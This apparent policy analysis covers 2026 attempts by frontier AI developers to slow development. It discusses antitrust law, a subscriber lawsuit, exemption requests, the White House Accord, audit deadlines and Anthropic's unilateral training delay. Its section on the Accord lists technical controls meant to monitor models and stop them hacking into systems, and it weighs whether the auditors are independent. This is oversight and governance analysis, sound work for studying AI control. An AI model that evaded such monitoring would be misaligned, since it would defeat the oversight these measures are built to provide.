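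Two companies had promised to let inspectors in, and four executives had said that the industry should slow down, but none of this set a limit on how fast companies could develop AI.

A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken. In July, senior staff at several leading developers had signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, says Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Such a condition protects a company from its competitors, but it also lets any one of them prevent the slowdown.

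Even if every developer agreed to slow down, they would struggle to check one another. As The New Indian Express points out, the test-ban treaty of 1963 covered only nuclear tests that countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. Later arms agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a more advanced model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

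### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include price-fixing and agreements between rivals whose only purpose is to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it.

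A slowdown could hurt customers even if no price rises. Suppose four companies each release a better model every four months and charge $20 a month. If one slows to eight months, its subscribers can switch to a rival, but if all four agree to do so, subscribers keep paying $20 for older models and have no better alternative. European regulators raised a similar objection when car makers agreed not to compete on making exhausts cleaner.

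Telling a rival about a security flaw is different, because nobody has to produce less. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies did it properly. The statement covered technical matters, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

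Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning could apply when AI companies share incident reports, weaknesses in their models or examples of misuse. The reasoning is less helpful to companies that want to discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. The tests that Amodei proposed fall in between. A shared test for dangerous abilities looks like a safety standard, but it can delay every company's products if they agree that none may proceed until its model passes. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies much more favorably if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable.

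Competition law also makes a slowdown harder to police. A company that had agreed to limit its training would want proof that its rivals had done the same, so it would need to learn about their computing power, training runs and release plans, the details competitors should be most careful about exchanging. An embedded evaluator could examine them privately and report only whether each company had stayed within the limit. Amodei's first step could therefore help with this legal problem as well as a practical one, although it wouldn't make the limit itself legal.

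### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. Meta is not a defendant.

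The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took much the same view in 1978, when it rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

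The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Rivals can reach one through public statements, but an executive who posts that he agrees with an essay may only be expressing an opinion. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as evidence that coordination began earlier, but that statement asked the government to act, which the plaintiffs accept companies are allowed to do.

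The plaintiffs may find it just as hard to show that subscribers lost anything. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. Unless the plaintiffs can identify a product the companies held back because of an agreement, a court may question whether the agreement had any effect.

As of 19 September, the four companies had not responded to the allegations. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a late-October analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, refers to antitrust "suits" over the alleged coordination, so more plaintiffs seem to have sued later.

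### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Others in the industry apparently wanted a broader exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about one that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

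OpenAI seemed less worried about the law. Altman said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

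FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the idea. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to new competitors. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic.

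Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law allowed for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security.

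The best argument for an exemption is that these assurances don't bind everyone who can sue. Officials can promise not to bring a case, but subscribers and state governments still can, and private plaintiffs can win triple damages. The broadcasters gave up even the parts of their code that the government's settlement had left alone. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to avoid a probably legal meeting that brings in no revenue and could lead to years of litigation.

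However, Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already cooperating, so uncertainty about the law had evidently not stopped them from talking. He said this a few days before the subscribers sued, and the companies may have become more cautious since.

Critics also fear that an exemption would protect companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford the safeguards Amodei wants, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the average of $200 million a year would be 40% of the revenue of a developer just meeting California's $500 million threshold.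 A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, but the cost could still be a serious burden.

A voluntary slowdown would not by itself hurt newcomers, because a small developer outside the agreement could keep working while the leaders waited, and might catch up. Newcomers would suffer if the leaders could agree on a pace and the government then imposed that pace and its costs on everyone. Ferguson objected to something close to this combination.

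These officials' assurances cover sharing safety information and working together on security, and none of them said that rivals may agree to slow development. Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for withholding incident reports from rivals, but a more serious obstacle to a joint slowdown.

Woodward's department was reportedly considering new guidance in September, and Mondaq's later analysis described it as still under consideration. Companies could also use the department's business-review process, in which they describe a specific plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. Courts may find official guidance persuasive, but an agency can't create an exemption that Congress has not passed, as Judge Greene told the broadcasters in 1982.

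### The accord with the White House

Trump had no interest in a slowdown and called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives who signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI.

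The companies promised four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor models during training and use, look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from hacking or getting into systems unexpectedly.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

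Some companies were already doing part of this. The audit and the board committee are a bigger improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which no one was assigned to check.

The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, including Ferguson, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

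The Accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company does more voluntarily when it thinks a law is likely, and this wording makes a law sound neither likely nor near. Trump had also just praised the companies for their "self-policing". The signatories have more reason to worry about legislation from Congress and the states. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same elements as the Accord, and states such as Illinois have already made audits compulsory.

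The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise separate antitrust concerns. The FTC is unlikely to sue over meetings that the president asked for, because its chairman helps lead the president's AI task force. But the broadcasters also had official support for their code, and that support did not protect them. The companies would be safer discussing how to test a control than discussing when to release a model.

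Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House commitments in 2023 but are not among the Accord's six signatories. Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are also absent. These companies did not necessarily refuse to sign, because the White House may not have asked them. The Accord is nevertheless written as if on behalf of companies "training and deploying frontier models", and far more companies deploy such models than train them.

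### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for some of the steps. CNA reported the main terms from a White House statement. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes one part of the same statement more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Step | Date | What an outsider could check |
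|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Perhaps only the company's word that it met |

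These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. If a company has announced no roadmap by New Year, anyone can see that it has missed the deadline. But the roadmap only has to describe how and when the company will introduce its controls, so a company can meet the December deadline before the controls work. The wording on the board committee is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January.

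All four deadlines the companies had agreed to were still ahead when the White House issued its statement, so nobody could yet confirm that any of them had complied. The Seoul deadline suggests that the large developers will probably produce their documents on time, and that what the documents contain will matter more than when they appear.

### Who would audit the companies

The Accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the same firm that designed them. It could also ask for a narrow audit and let customers assume a favourable report covers the whole system. Two companies could both meet the requirement even if one audit was far more rigorous than the other.

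Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and the article discloses this. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors and suggests accreditation where appropriate, both of which would favour firms like hers. The gap she identifies is still real. California seems to have seen the same problem, since it passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors.

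Under the Accord, an AI company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the company chooses to publish the audit or share it with the government, nobody outside the company will be able to react to a bad result. INPO also kept its grades from the public, but other nuclear operators, the plants' insurer and the regulator learned enough to put pressure on a bad plant.

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told AP that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the dangers. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Both may be right, because an audit can help a company that wants to find its own faults but may do little to restrain one that doesn't.

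### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done by themselves

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up about half its lead.

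Unlike Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, this delay did not depend on what rivals did. It also avoided the antitrust problem, since even the subscribers who sued accept that a company may slow down alone.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the training begin. The prospectus for Anthropic's November public share sale offers a partial check. Filed on 26 October, it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that the company did postpone something. Securities law doesn't require the company to delay, however.

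Anthropic also continued much of its work during the delay, including product releases and smaller research projects, as Amodei acknowledged. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his account that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. That would be a real sacrifice for the company, but the figures come from Anthropic.

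Anthropic let the outside evaluator METR review internal data and interview staff. This was enough for METR to publish an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, nevertheless thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

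The American Conservative questions METR's independence because, it says, METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR's finding of rapid progress doesn't establish whether METR is independent. It gives little reason to think METR was helping Anthropic look cautious, but rapid progress wouldn't embarrass a company that is selling shares. The finding also came before Amodei announced the delay, so it can't show whether the delay had any effect.

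OpenAI answered the second essay within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed a future rule setting flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but OpenAI has not promised to adopt it on a given date.

Amodei did not think voluntary measures were enough. In September he had already called regulation the most effective way to slow the industry, because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate, and he now argued that only a law could secure wide compliance. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company exempts safety research and decides for itself what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.
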